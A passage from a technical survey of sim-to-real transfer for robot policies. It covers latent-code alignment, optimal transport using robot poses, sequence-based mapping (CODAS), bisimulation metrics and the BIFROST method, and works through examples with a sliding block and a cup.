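
The dynamics loss of Yoneda and colleagues can detect the reversal because it uses the action. An action a changes the code by a in simulation and by ca in reality. Networks that have learned the simulated rule therefore make two prediction errors of size |(1 − c)a|, which disappear only at c = 1. A constant offset causes no such error, so the dynamics loss cannot replace the alignment loss.

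Even both losses together may not correct a bad start. If a² averages 1, their sum is

25(c² − 1)² + 2(1 − c)².

From c = −0.2, small downhill steps lead to a local minimum near c = −0.96, where the controller still diverges. In this example, removing that minimum requires giving the dynamics loss more than about six times as much weight. Leaving out the dynamics loss made little difference in the tests by Yoneda and colleagues, which suggests that such reversals were uncommon there.

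Codes with many numbers can have more symmetries than a simple reversal. Yu and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, whose training draws the codes towards a chosen distribution, usually a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Rotating such a distribution leaves it unchanged, so matching distributions cannot determine the right orientation. The orientation has to come from the starting weights and the reconstruction loss, which may be part of why the method works.

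### When to expect marginal alignment to work

Marginal alignment is most promising when the domains differ in appearance but hardly in physics, when both datasets cover the same situations about equally often, and when the encoder for real observations starts out roughly right. The UR-5 and drone tests largely met these conditions, and both adapted an encoder already trained in simulation.

Similar coverage can be hard to get because a robot's own mistakes affect what it sees. *RePo* (2023), which adapts an encoder while keeping the rest of a latent world model frozen, notes that a poor encoder can lead the policy into states it never visited in training. The unadapted UR-5 policy, for example, kept driving the gripper to the edge of the table. If Yoneda and colleagues had collected their real images with this policy, an exact match would have given many images of the edge codes that stand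 for other positions. They avoided this by collecting images with random movements in both domains.

*RePo* uses a support constraint, which requires real codes to stay within the region of the training codes but allows their frequencies to differ. It would allow, for example, a cup to be on the left in 80% of simulated scenes but only 20% of real ones. It would not reject the reversed code, because −x covers the same range as x when the positions are symmetric. It also does not help with a truly new situation, for which no existing code may be right.

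An engineer can detect some wrong matches by collecting asymmetric data. If the robot visits positions −3, −1, 1 and 5 in both domains, the reversed codes are 3, 1, −1 and −5, and MMD is no longer zero. The state-prediction test described earlier is more reliable and needs only some real images with measured positions.

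## How can a method find which simulated and real observations belong together?

A method can identify which simulated and real observations belong together from pairs that an engineer constructs, from the robot's poses or actions, or from the order of events. Such evidence can rule out errors like the reversed code, which matching the overall distributions does not correct. In one comparison on a physical arm, matching codes and poses jointly raised success from 10% to 40% in conditions that the real training data did not cover. However, these methods usually assume that both domains have the same physics. If friction or load differs, they can give the same code to two observations that require different actions.

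### Pairs made on purpose

Given matched pairs, an engineer can train the encoder to reduce the distance between the two codes in each pair. In the earlier example, the real encoder returns z = cx and the positions have a variance of 5, so the average squared distance is 5(c − 1)². Its only minimum is at c = 1, so training corrects even an encoder that starts with the wrong sign.

*UniLatent* (2026) uses paired images to transfer a policy from one robot arm to another, rather than from simulation to reality. The problem is similar because two arms look different to the camera even when their grippers are in the same place. A simulator renders both arms with their fingertips at the same position and orientation, in front of the same camera and background. Each robot has its own encoder, and both encoders start as copies of DINOv2. The target robot's encoder stays frozen, while the source robot's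 encoder is trained on about 100,000 such pairs to minimize the squared distance between its features for the source image and the frozen encoder's features for the target image. The policy then learns from source demonstrations through the trained encoder and runs on the target robot through the frozen one.

Freezing the target encoder fixes the codes that the policy will receive when it runs. As in the method of Tzeng and colleagues, it also rules out giving every image the same code. In the tests with real robots, freezing keeps training on rendered pairs from changing DINOv2, which learned from real images and processes the real camera's images. A fixed target also gives several source robots the same coordinates. In one simulated task, 100 demonstrations from each of two source arms led to 91% success on a third arm, about the same as the 92% from 200 demonstrations on one of them.

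In simulation, policies trained on 300 demonstrations per task with a Franka arm were tested on two other arms without further training. They succeeded 76.0% of the time across three tasks. The best competing method, which translates the source images into images of the target robot, reached 44.5%. The clearest evidence that the pairs help is that a policy using the original DINOv2 for both robots averaged only about 12%, with the same demonstrations and the same kind of policy head.

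The choice of pairs mattered too. When the engineers drew poses from the whole workspace instead of favouring those common in manipulation, success at closing a box lid fell from 93% to 60% on one arm and from 81% to 32% on the other. The method also helped with the same robot but a new camera viewpoint, raising success from 62% to 89%.

On physical robots, the policy learned from xArm demonstrations and then from ten Franka demonstrations per task. It succeeded in 27 of 30 trials on the Franka arm, compared with 11 of 30 for a policy trained on the Franka demonstrations alone. Pretraining on translated images gave 23 of 30, and chance could easily account for the difference between 23 and 27. The trials show that the xArm demonstrations were useful, but not how much of the benefit came from aligning the codes, because *UniLatent* reports no real-robot test of a policy trained on the same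 xArm demonstrations with an unaligned encoder.

Simulated and real observations are harder to pair, because a renderer can produce only the simulated half. *BIFROST* starts from recordings in the target domain, resets the simulator to a recorded configuration and replays the recorded actions.

### Optimal transport in a table of four costs

Without paired observations, a method has to infer which simulated and real observations correspond. Optimal transport does this by assigning a penalty to every possible match and looking for the matching plan with the lowest total penalty. It generalises the matching behind the Wasserstein distance because it can divide one observation's weight among several partners.

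Suppose a gripper hovers over a cup that is either on the left (position −1) or on the right (position 1). The simulation encoder returns the cup's position, and the real encoder returns the position with its sign reversed. The squared distances between the codes are as follows.

| | Real, cup on the left (code 1) | Real, cup on the right (code −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, cup on the left (code −1) | 4 | 0 |
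| Simulated, cup on the right (code 1) | 0 | 4 |

Each observation has a weight of ½. In a transport plan Π, Π_ij is the weight moved from simulated observation i to real observation j. The plan's total cost is Σ Π_ij · C_ij, where C_ij is the cost in the table. Every row and column of the plan must add up to ½, so if the plan puts weight p on each of the two correct matches, it must put ½ − p on each of the wrong ones. The total cost is then 8p, which is lowest when p = 0. That plan matches left with right at zero cost, so the encoder has nothing to correct.

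In *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues therefore align the joint distribution of codes and other evidence about the robot's behaviour. Their cost has the form

C_ij = α₁ · (distance between codes) + α₂ · (distance between robot poses),

where α₁ and α₂ are weights. The pose comes from the robot's own sensors and can be, for example, the position and orientation of the gripper. In the example, the gripper's position is −1 or 1 in both domains. With squared distances, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 2, the table becomes:

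| | Real, cup on the left | Real, cup on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, cup on the left | 4 + 0 = 4 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Simulated, cup on the right | 0 + 8 = 8 | 4 + 0 = 4 |

The total cost is now 8 − 8p, which is lowest at p = ½, where the plan matches left with left and right with right. Training then holds this plan fixed and changes the encoder to lower the cost. The encoder cannot change the poses, so it has to bring the matched codes together, which here means undoing the reversal.

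However, the pose weight α₂ must be large enough. With α₂ = 0.5, each wrong match has a cost of only 2, while each right one still has a cost of 4. The plan then keeps the wrong matches, and the encoder cannot lower their cost because it comes entirely from the poses.

Cheng and colleagues first derive the method using actions, since observations that call for similar actions should have similar codes. But controllers and their action representations can differ between simulation and a remotely operated robot, so different commands may produce the same behaviour. The implementation uses poses instead because they are more consistent.

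### When real data covers only part of the task

Ordinary transport has to match every observation with a partner, which causes trouble if the real demonstrations cover fewer situations because there are only 10 to 25 of them and 1,000 simulated ones, as in the real-robot experiments of Cheng and colleagues. Suppose half of the simulated observations in a batch show a cup on the left and half show it on the right, while all the real ones show it on the left. Even if both encoders are perfect, transport must match simulated cups on the right with real cups on the left. Training then pulls their codes together, and the policy loses information about where the cup is.

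Unbalanced transport relaxes the requirement. Cheng and colleagues use the loss

L_UOT = minimum over Π of Σ Π_ij · C_ij + ε · Σ Π_ij · log Π_ij + τ · KL(row sums ‖ p) + τ · KL(column sums ‖ q),

where p and q are the weights that the observations would have in ordinary transport. The two KL terms penalise a plan for moving more or less than these weights, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The term with ε spreads the plan over several matches, which allows a fast algorithm to find it by rescaling rows and columns in turn.

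In the example, a match between two left-hand scenes has a transport cost of 0, and a match between a simulated right-hand scene and a real left-hand one has a transport cost of 4 + 8 = 12. If we ignore the ε term, the right-hand scenes move e^(−12/τ) times as much weight as the left-hand ones. For τ = 4, this is about 5%, so the right-hand scenes have little influence on the encoder. With a very large τ, the method behaves like ordinary transport.

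A small τ can also weaken correct matches if the codes start far apart. In the example with reversed codes, each correct match has a cost of 4. With τ = 1, the plan would move only about 14% of the total weight, which would make the correction slow.

It is unclear how much the unbalanced form contributed in practice, because Cheng and colleagues report no comparison with ordinary transport. They did vary τ from 0.0001 to 1 on two simulated tasks, and success outside the area of the target demonstrations stayed between 20% and 28% on one task and between 56% and 67% on the other. (Plain co-training reached 14% and 60%.)

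There is better evidence for how they choose the observations in each batch. A batch for the transport loss contains only 128 observations from each domain. If the method draws them at random, one domain may supply mostly moments when the robot is reaching for the cup and the other mostly moments when it is putting the cup down, and no good match exists. Cheng and colleagues therefore compare whole demonstrations first. Dynamic time warping aligns two pose sequences that pass through similar positions at different speeds and returns a distance d̄, normalised for their length. The method then favours pairs of similar demonstrations, with the sampling weight

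w = 1 / (1 + e^(10 · (d̄ − 0.01))).

A pair at distance 0.01 has a weight of 0.5, and a pair at distance 0.3 has a weight of about 0.05. The method draws individual moments from the chosen pair for the batch.

Comparing whole demonstrations gives more information than comparing single poses. At the start of each trial, the gripper may be in the same place wherever the cup stands, but its later path shows where the cup was. On a simulated task of stacking blocks from a new camera angle, a policy trained on batches sampled with this comparison performed about as well as one trained on batches in which every state appeared in both domains. With random sampling, the policy generalised poorly to starting positions outside the target demonstrations.

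### How much transport with poses improves a policy

Cheng and colleagues add the transport loss to co-training. They compare this with co-training alone, a method that uses MMD to pull the average codes together, and training on target data alone. In the simulated tests, the target is a second simulator with a different camera angle or table texture, and there are ten target demonstrations per task. The table shows average success for policies that use camera images.

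| Target domain | Transport with poses | Co-training | MMD | Target data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second simulator, starting positions covered by target data | 78% | 71% | 50% | 48% |
| Second simulator, other starting positions | 36% | 28% | 30% | 0% |
| Real robot, conditions covered by real data | 73% | 53% | not reported | 47% |
| Real robot, other conditions | 40% | 10% | not reported | 0% |

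(The paper's individual results for MMD in the second row average 27%, slightly less than the 30% it gives.)

Where target data covered the starting positions, MMD did worse than co-training alone. Cheng and colleagues suggest that matching averages disrupts the structure the task needs, which would fit the theoretical warnings about marginal alignment. Adding poses avoided this drop in performance and gave a modest gain over co-training.

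The average for uncovered starting positions combines very different results for the two visual changes. According to the project page, transport succeeded 63% of the time with a new table texture, compared with 51% for co-training. With the camera rotated by 20 degrees, the success rates were only 11% and 6%. Transport therefore did not solve the combination of a new viewpoint and new starting positions.

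The largest reported gains are on the real robot, in conditions the real demonstrations did not cover. Transport raised success from 0% to 40% at stacking a cube from new starting positions, and from 30% to 70% at putting a box with a new texture into a bin. At fitting a square part onto a peg from new starting positions, it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 0% for co-training.

Neither the paper nor the project page gives the number of real trials. Every real success rate for an individual task is a multiple of 10%, which is consistent with ten trials per task. If so, the averages of 40% and 10% represent 12 and 3 successes in 30 trials. Chance alone would produce a difference that large in fewer than one in fifty comparisons, but no single task would be conclusive. The paper has no error bars because Cheng and colleagues considered the extra real trials needed for them impractical.

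The gains were smaller for policies that used point clouds, which are sets of measured surface points, here without colour. In uncovered real conditions, the success rate was 67% with transport and 50% with co-training. A policy trained only on simulated point clouds reached 48%, while the corresponding policy with camera images never succeeded, so alignment probably had less of an appearance gap to remove. Lei and colleagues later tested transport-based alignment and two other co-training techniques independently and found that the improvements were often unstable or marginal.

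### Order in time

A recording also shows the order of observations and what the robot did between them. *Cross-Modal Domain Adaptation for Cost-Efficient Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) introduces CODAS, a method that uses this information to map camera images to a simulator's numerical states. A policy first learns in simulation from positions and velocities, so no simulated images have to be rendered. CODAS then learns the mapping, so the same policy can act on target images.

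Chen and colleagues argue that matching distributions makes this problem ill-posed, meaning that the requirements allow more than one solution. The reversed code is an example. Methods that translate between two kinds of images partly avoid the problem, because a rendered cup and a photographed cup have similar outlines in similar places. An image and a list of joint angles have no such resemblance to guide the mapping.

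A method can use recorded actions to detect a reversed mapping, as in the dynamics loss of Yoneda and colleagues, because such a mapping makes the mapped state move in the wrong direction. Since this check misses a constant offset, the method must also match the overall distributions.

CODAS builds the actions into the mapping. A recurrent network predicts the present state from the previous mapped state, the previous action and the new image:

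ŝ_t = g(ŝ_(t−1), a_(t−1)) + α · Δ_t.

Here g is a model of the simulator's dynamics, and Δ_t is a correction based on the image. Each component of Δ_t is between −1 and 1, so the constant α limits how far the image can move the state from the predicted one. A decoder must also reconstruct the image from the state. A discriminator compares whole sequences of mapped states and actions with sequences from the simulator.

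Chen and colleagues tested CODAS on six control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The target domain was images rendered from the same simulator, with 600 recorded trajectories per task. With CODAS, the policies kept about 85% of their original performance on average. Two adversarial methods that matched the distribution of individual states did well on only two of the tasks, in which the episode continues however badly the robot moves. Even there, their mapped states were much less accurate than those of CODAS, so a policy can earn a good reward even when the mapping is wrong.

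One of these methods, CycleGAN, also requires that translating an image into a state and back returns the original image. CycleGAN performed about the same as the method without this requirement. The requirement may not help because the reversed code also meets it, as reversing a number twice returns the original number.

Removing parts of CODAS gave further evidence that sequences matter. The recurrent network was important for a hopping robot and a double pendulum, and giving the discriminator whole sequences improved results for the double pendulum and a walking robot. But sequences were not always enough. On four tasks with a simulated hand, CODAS kept 89% of the original reward at opening a door, 82% at hammering and 70% at turning a pen, but only 9% at carrying a ball to a random location. Chen and colleagues suspect that this last task needs more data because its goal varies. They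 did not test CODAS on a real robot.

### When equal poses have different meanings

Methods that rely on poses need the two domains to report poses in the same way. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly*, write this assumption as

P_sim(p | s) ≈ P_real(p | s),

where p contains the joint positions and velocities and s is the full physical state, including contacts. The assumption is reasonable for a well-calibrated robot. But it says only that the same physical state gives the same pose reading. Matching observations by pose relies on the converse, that the same pose indicates the same state, and this does not follow.

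The sliding block is a counterexample. While the block approaches the edge, the arm waits beside the table in the same pose in both domains. If the images also look alike, the distance between the observations is almost zero, so transport pulls their codes together. But one block will stop and the other will fall, and the arm should catch only the one that falls.

A difference in load has the same effect. Suppose a controller holds a joint in place like a spring with a stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian. An extra mass of 1 kg, held out horizontally 0.5 m from the joint, adds a torque of about 4.9 newton-metres. The joint sags by 0.025 radians, and the hand ends up about 1.2 cm too low. The policy must command a higher target to hold the same pose, so the right action differs even though the pose and image match.

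A cost based on actions would reflect this difference, because the demonstrator would have to give a different command. It would also reflect differences that come only from the controllers, which is why Cheng and colleagues preferred poses. They state that their method addresses only visual gaps, and they tested it on slow grasping tasks, where they expect differences in dynamics to matter less. Their results are therefore not evidence that the method works when friction or load changes the right action.

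Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the simulator and target have different physics. For the hopping robot, they set the friction in the source simulator to 1.2, 1.6 and 2 times that of the target. CODAS tolerated the two smaller changes, but performance fell when friction doubled. The policy may have caused some of the drop, as in Lin and Sun's gravity tests. Performance fell further when a weaker policy had recorded the data. In both cases, even correctly mapped sequences would differ from those in the simulator, so forcing them to match can introduce errors.

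Wang and colleagues use poses without having to match observations between domains. In simulation, they train an encoder to predict changes in the robot's joint positions and velocities from changes in its camera images and force readings. Taking differences cancels constant errors, such as a force sensor always reading 2 newtons too high. Lighting and texture carry little information about how the joints move, so this training does little to make the encoder represent them. Policies trained on the frozen encoder succeeded in an average of 93.3% of real trials across four assembly tasks, 2.7 percentage points less than in simulation.

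Wang and colleagues treat differences in contact and motion as a separate problem. They vary the simulator's physics while the policy learns, rather than expecting the encoder to close this dynamics gap. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Optimal Transport and Dataset Constraint* considers datasets with different dynamics and proposes another approach, which is to align transitions, since these include the outcome of an action. For the sliding block, comparing outcomes would reveal the difference that is not visible in the pose.

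## Can codes be defined by consequences instead of appearance?

An encoder can be trained to give two situations similar codes when the same actions bring similar rewards in both and lead to similar next situations. This relation, called bisimulation, ignores appearance but distinguishes a block that will stop from one that will fall. Neural networks can only approximate it. BIFROST, which applies the idea across simulation and reality, came first in all four of its transfer tests, but its lead was clear in only one. Its training assumes that paired simulated and real recordings have equivalent consequences, which may be false when the physics differs.

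### A distance built from rewards and next situations

Two situations are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to bisimilar situations. The definition refers to itself, but a simple procedure can apply it. It starts with all situations in one group, splits any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching other groups, and stops when no group needs splitting.

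Exact equivalence is too strict in practice. If an uncaught block falls off one table with a probability of 50% and off another with 51%, the two situations are not bisimilar, although the difference hardly matters. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, analysed a version for situations from two different worlds:

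d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r′(s′, a)| + γ · W_d( P(· | s, a), P′(· | s′, a) ) ].

Here r and r′ are the rewards in the two worlds, P and P′ are the probabilities of the next situations, and γ is the discount factor. W_d is the Wasserstein distance between P and P′, with d as the distance between individual next situations.

In one example, γ = 0.9 and a block slides at 1 m/s in each of four situations. Catching the block carries a 1-point penalty and ends the episode. An uncaught block either stops without penalty or goes over the edge, which carries a 10-point penalty one step later.

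| Situation | Observation | Friction μ | If the arm leaves the block alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rendered, 0.3 m from the edge | 0.5 | It stops |
| B | Photographed, 0.3 m from the edge | 0.5 | It stops |
| C | Photographed, 0.3 m from the edge | 0.1 | It falls |
| D | Rendered, 0.05 m from the edge | 0.5 | It falls |

The computation starts with every distance at 0 and applies the formula repeatedly. In the first pass only the immediate rewards count. These are the same in all four situations, so their distances stay at 0, but the distance between a stopped block and one going over the edge becomes 10. In the second pass, leaving the block alone takes B to a stopped block and C to one going over the edge, so

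d(B, C) = 0 + 0.9 · 10 = 9.

Catching the block contributes 0, and the formula keeps the larger value. Further passes change nothing.

The distance between B and C is 9, even though they look the same. A and B look different, but their distance is 0. C and D differ in rendering, position and friction, but their distance is also 0 if a catch works equally well in both and we ignore the exact time of the fall. For the two tables where the block falls with probabilities of 50% and 51%, only one percentage point of probability has to move, so the distance is 0.9 · 0.01 · 10 = 0.09.

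Physical differences that never affect a reward don't add to the distance. If μ is 0.4, the block stops a few centimetres later than in A, but the distance from A is still 0. A latent dynamics model that predicts positions would need different codes for the two cases, as the minimum distance derived earlier shows.

### What a small distance guarantees

Tao and colleagues prove that the best achievable values of two situations differ by at most d. For B and C, d is 9, but the best values are 0 and −1, so they differ by only 1. The limit is loose because the formula for d uses the action with the largest difference. Here that action is leaving the block alone, which a good policy would not do on the smooth table.

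They also limit the loss from transferring a policy. Let f assign a simulated situation to each real one, so that in the real situation s′ the robot takes the action that suits f(s′). If the policy is optimal in simulation, its expected return in reality falls short of the best possible by at most

2 / (1 − γ) · max over s′ of d(f(s′), s′).

If f maps C to A, the robot leaves the block alone and scores 8 points less than it would with a catch, while the bound on this loss is 180. If f maps C to D, the robot catches the block, and the bound is 0. A policy trained only on a rough simulated table can therefore act correctly on a smooth real one if the encoder gives the fast-sliding block the same code as a block much closer to the edge. The encoder needs evidence of the low friction to do this, such as a history of observations.

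The bound weakens as γ approaches 1, and at γ = 0.99 the factor in front is already 200. Tao and colleagues checked their results on randomly generated problems with 20 states, where they could compute the distances directly. With camera images, an engineer has to approximate them.

### From process theory to neural networks

Bisimulation comes from concurrency theory, where Park and Milner used it around 1980 to compare the behaviour of computing processes. Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic processes, and Givan, Dean and Greig applied it to MDPs in 2003. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) extends the earlier distance for finite MDPs to continuous quantities such as position and speed.

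Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, brought the idea to deep reinforcement learning. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains an encoder so that distances between codes approximate bisimulation distances. It takes pairs of observations with codes z_i and z_j and lowers

( ‖z_i − z_j‖ − |r_i − r_j| − γ · W_ij )²,

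where W_ij is the distance between the next codes that a latent dynamics model predicts. To avoid searching over all actions, DBC uses only those of the current policy.

When videos played behind simulated robots, DBC learned substantially better than methods that reconstruct the image. In a driving simulator, cars controlled with DBC travelled 179 m on average, compared with 123 m for reinforcement learning directly from the images. These tests changed the images but not the physics, so they concern only the appearance gap.

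The codes also depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that an encoder trained for walking could be reused for standing and running, but they expect it to fail when the task is picking up objects. Objects don't affect the reward for walking, so the encoder isn't trained to represent them.

### Earlier methods with frozen dynamics

Some transfer methods before BIFROST used consequences in a simpler way, training an encoder to fit a frozen latent dynamics model, as Yoneda and colleagues did. *Sim-to-real via latent prediction* (Rizzardo, Chen and Caldwell, 2023) applied this approach to a robot arm that pushes a 6 cm cube to a fixed target on a table. In simulation, they trained an encoder, a prediction network and a decoder. The prediction network takes a code and an action and predicts the next code and the reward, and the decoder turns the predicted code into the next image. For the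 transfer, they froze the policy and the prediction network and retrained only the encoder and decoder while the policy collected data in the new environment.

The frozen network helps keep the codes usable by the old policy, because it would generally make wrong predictions from reversed or rotated codes. When Rizzardo and colleagues left this network out, retraining lowered success to about the level of a random policy, even in tests where the unadapted policy had scored well above that level.

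On the real arm, success rose from at most 10% to 80% after 550 episodes (about five hours) and to 90% after 990. The method was less useful for a large change of viewpoint. In a simulated test with the camera moved to the side of the table, it took 1,200 episodes to reach 80% success, while training a new agent in the original simulation took 1,020. The method doesn't require paired images, but it requires real rewards, which depend on the cube's position.

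*Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation Skill Transfer using Latent Space Alignment* (Wang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) transfers policies between different robot arms. Encoders map each arm's states and actions to shared codes, and decoders turn shared actions back into commands. For a new arm, new encoders and decoders are trained on random, unpaired movements, without rewards. An adversarial loss matches the overall distributions of the two arms' codes. A cycle-consistency loss requires that translating a state and action to the other arm and back returns the original. A latent dynamics loss requires the codes to fit frozen models from the first arm.

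In one test the right answer was known, because the policy had learned from the gripper's position and the new encoder had to compute this position from the arm's seven joint angles.

| Training of the new encoder | Position error | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 0.7 cm | 163 |
| Without the latent dynamics loss | 4.7 cm | 41 |
| Method of Yoneda and colleagues, without cycle consistency | 3.9 cm | 53 |
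| Paired data | 0.3 cm | 166 |

The large error without the latent dynamics loss fits the earlier argument that cycle consistency cannot rule out a reversed code. Training with the losses together gave a result close to the one with paired data.

On two other simulated arms, the transferred policies earned between 67% and 88% of the reward of policies trained directly on those arms. A policy trained on a simulated Panda arm controlled a real xArm6, which lifted a cube in 7 of 10 trials and completed a pick-and-place task in 6 of 10. Wang, Bhatt and colleagues report no results for competing methods on the real arm.

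A frozen dynamics model can also cause errors if the physics differs between simulation and reality. Suppose the model predicts that the block will slide 7.5 cm, as on the rough table, but the real block slides 9.5 cm. The encoder can then lower the latent dynamics loss by encoding every distance as 21% shorter than it is.

### How BIFROST trains its encoder

*BIFROST* includes rewards and next codes when comparing the two domains. It encodes histories from both domains with the same recurrent network. It trains on paired segments, which the engineer obtains by replaying real recordings in the simulator. Printed markers in the real scene provide the object positions for resetting the simulator. Friction and motor delays stay at the simulator's default values. Each moment in a pair contains a simulated observation, a real observation, the action and the real reward.

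Write z_sim and z_real for the paired codes. Training lowers the sum of three losses, the last two multiplied by adjustable weights. The reward loss trains a network R to predict the real reward from either code:

L_reward = average of (R(z_sim, a) − r_real)² + (R(z_real, a) − r_real)².

The dynamics loss trains a model that predicts the next code z_next within each domain. The prediction is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and k is the length of the code:

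L_dyn = average of ‖m − z_next‖² / (2σ²) + (k/2) · ln σ².

A larger σ reduces the penalty for an inaccurate mean but increases the logarithmic term, so the model cannot lower its loss by always predicting a very wide spread.

The alignment loss is the Wasserstein distance between the next codes predicted from z_sim and from z_real. A separate network measures this distance; it is also called a critic, although it does not estimate the values of actions. The critic assigns a number to each code, and its output may change by at most 1 per unit of code distance. Training maximizes the difference between the critic's average outputs for the two sets of codes. If all simulated next codes were at 0 and all real ones at 2, a critic that returned the code itself would give the largest possible difference, 2, which is the Wasserstein distance. The encoder and dynamics model then learn to reduce this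 difference.

The policy then learns in simulation from the frozen encoder's codes, with rewards from R, which is also frozen. The same encoder and policy run on the real robot without further training.

BIFROST appeals to the value bound of Tao and colleagues, but the bound does not cover the trained encoder. The bisimulation distance takes the maximum over all actions and compares the rewards from each domain, while BIFROST's losses average over the recorded actions and use only real rewards. Low losses on the recorded pairs also give no guarantee for situations outside the recordings, where BIFROST warns that the policy may exploit unreliable codes.

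### Results in mazes and on a low-cost arm

In two tests, a robot had to find one of three coloured goals in a maze, and the target was a second simulator. One test showed the maze from above. The source was a flat drawing in which the robot reached any commanded speed instantly, and the target was a three-dimensional scene with inertia. The other test used the robot's forward-facing colour and depth camera. The source simplified the robot's motion, while the target modelled the contact between wheels and ground. In each test, 200 target recordings gave about 4,600 paired segments.

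The other two tests transferred policies to a real SO-101, a low-cost arm, using 200 remotely operated recordings and about 6,000 segments. In one, the arm pushed a T-shaped block to a target position, and friction and contact differed between simulation and reality. In the other, called visual servoing, the arm moved to a configuration shown in an image, and the main difference from simulation was the friction, play and flexibility in the real motors.

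The table gives averages over ten training runs for the mazes and three for the real arm. BDA uses adversarial training to adapt images and dynamics separately.

| Method | Maze from above, success | Maze from robot's view, success | Real T-shaped block, success | Real visual servoing, joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 19% | 3% | 18% | 10.4° |
| Target data only | 46% | 16% | 25% | 9.2° |
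| BDA | 67% | 34% | 42% | 8.2° |
| Co-training by imitation | 59% | 37% | 33% | 9.2° |
| Co-training by reinforcement learning on recordings | 63% | 17% | 28% | 11.8° |
| BIFROST | 68% | 50% | 50% | 7.6° |

BIFROST's clearest gain is in the maze seen from the robot's own camera, where it leads the next best method by 13 percentage points. In the maze seen from above, it is practically level with BDA. With the real T-shaped block, it leads BDA by 8 points, but the standard deviations between training runs are 7 and 9 points. With only three runs each, chance could easily produce this lead, and the same is true of visual servoing.

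The results also don't isolate the benefit of alignment. BIFROST treats co-training by reinforcement learning as the version without alignment. Both methods use the same recordings, but only BIFROST's policy can also train in the simulator. A cleaner test would remove only the alignment loss and train the policy in the same way.

Other tests removed or replaced single parts of the method, using the maze from the robot's view. The average return in the target was 0.25 with the full method, 0.21 without the reward loss and 0.23 without the dynamics loss, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Replacing the critic with a comparison of predicted averages lowered the return more, to 0.13. Such a comparison treats two predictions with the same average but different spreads as identical, so the model can still encode the domain in the spread.

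### When all rewards are the same

A code based on rewards can lose almost all information if the rewards hardly vary. For example, an untrained policy might always catch the sliding block. DBC compares situations only under the policy's own actions, and a catch subtracts 1 point on both tables and ends the episode, so the distance between B and C is 0 instead of 9. An encoder that fits this distance gives both blocks the same code, and the policy can no longer learn to leave the block on the rough table alone while still catching the other.

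Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, derive a general relation. If every action has a certain outcome, and the policy visits situations with stable frequencies, then

average distance between situations = average difference in reward / (1 − γ).

Until a robot with a sparse reward first succeeds, all its rewards are equal, so giving every observation the same code fits the target distances perfectly. Conversely, the codes can grow without limit if the latent dynamics model keeps predicting next codes that are farther apart than the current ones, because the target distances depend on these predictions.

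To prevent this growth, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong limit the length of the codes. To prevent collapse, they add a reward for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, and train a network to infer the action from two successive codes, which requires the codes to include what the robot can influence. On a pole-balancing task that rewarded only angles within 1% of the usual range, DBC's codes grew out of control, but limiting their length solved the task. On a task of driving a car up a hill, with irrelevant numbers added to the observations, scores stayed close to zero for every method without the extra reward.

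Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the fixed weights that earlier methods give to differences in rewards and in next states. They propose weights that adapt during training, because the importance of each kind of difference varies between tasks and stages of learning.

BIFROST could suffer a similar collapse. A constant code would make its alignment loss zero and its dynamics easy to predict, so only the reward loss penalizes it. In the maze test without the reward loss, the codes did not collapse completely, since the policy still earned a return of 0.51 in the source simulator. But the mazes rewarded progress at every step, and visual servoing rewarded a smaller joint error, so these tests provide little evidence about sparse rewards.

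### When the same action has different consequences

A true bisimulation distance grows when the same action leads to different rewards. BIFROST's alignment loss instead pulls paired codes together regardless of what happens after the segment starts. In the paper's example, a gripper holds an object in reality but lets it slip in simulation. A millimetre's difference in starting position can cause this. The recordings no longer match after the slip, but training still treats them as equivalent.

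How merging the codes affects the policy depends on the real data. If every recording of the sliding block comes from the smooth table, merging may even help. When the real block falls, the paired simulated block has stopped, but R learns to predict the real penalty from the simulated block's code as well. R then predicts a penalty for leaving the block alone in simulation, so the policy learns to catch it, which is right on the real table.

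The loss can remove useful information if the real data includes both tables. Suppose two recorded segments, one from each table, start with the block at the same position and speed and have the same actions. The histories soon reveal the friction, because the block slows down faster on the rough table. But the simulator always uses its default friction of 0.5, so both real segments have the same simulated partner. Training pulls both real codes towards the partner's code, and therefore towards each other. If the block later falls in one recording and stops in the other, R is also trained to predict rewards of −10 and 0 from that one simulated code, and its best single prediction is −5.

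BIFROST suggests replacing the strict pairing in time with optimal transport between segments that behave alike. An engineer could also replay each recording with several friction values and keep the closest match, which would in effect estimate the hidden context from real data.

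## Should a policy still be able to tell simulation from reality?

A policy should be able to tell simulation from reality if the two require different actions for the same observation. If they differ only in appearance, telling them apart has no benefit and can limit what the policy learns from simulated data. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found both effects in a pushing task. Removing the visual differences between two domains lowered success when their physics differed and raised it when their physics was the same. One way to meet both needs is to give the policy an explicit domain label and align the rest of the latent representation across domains. When Lei and colleagues tested this approach on a physical arm, it succeeded in 147 of 270 trials, compared with 104 for ordinary co-training.

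### How simulated examples influence a real action

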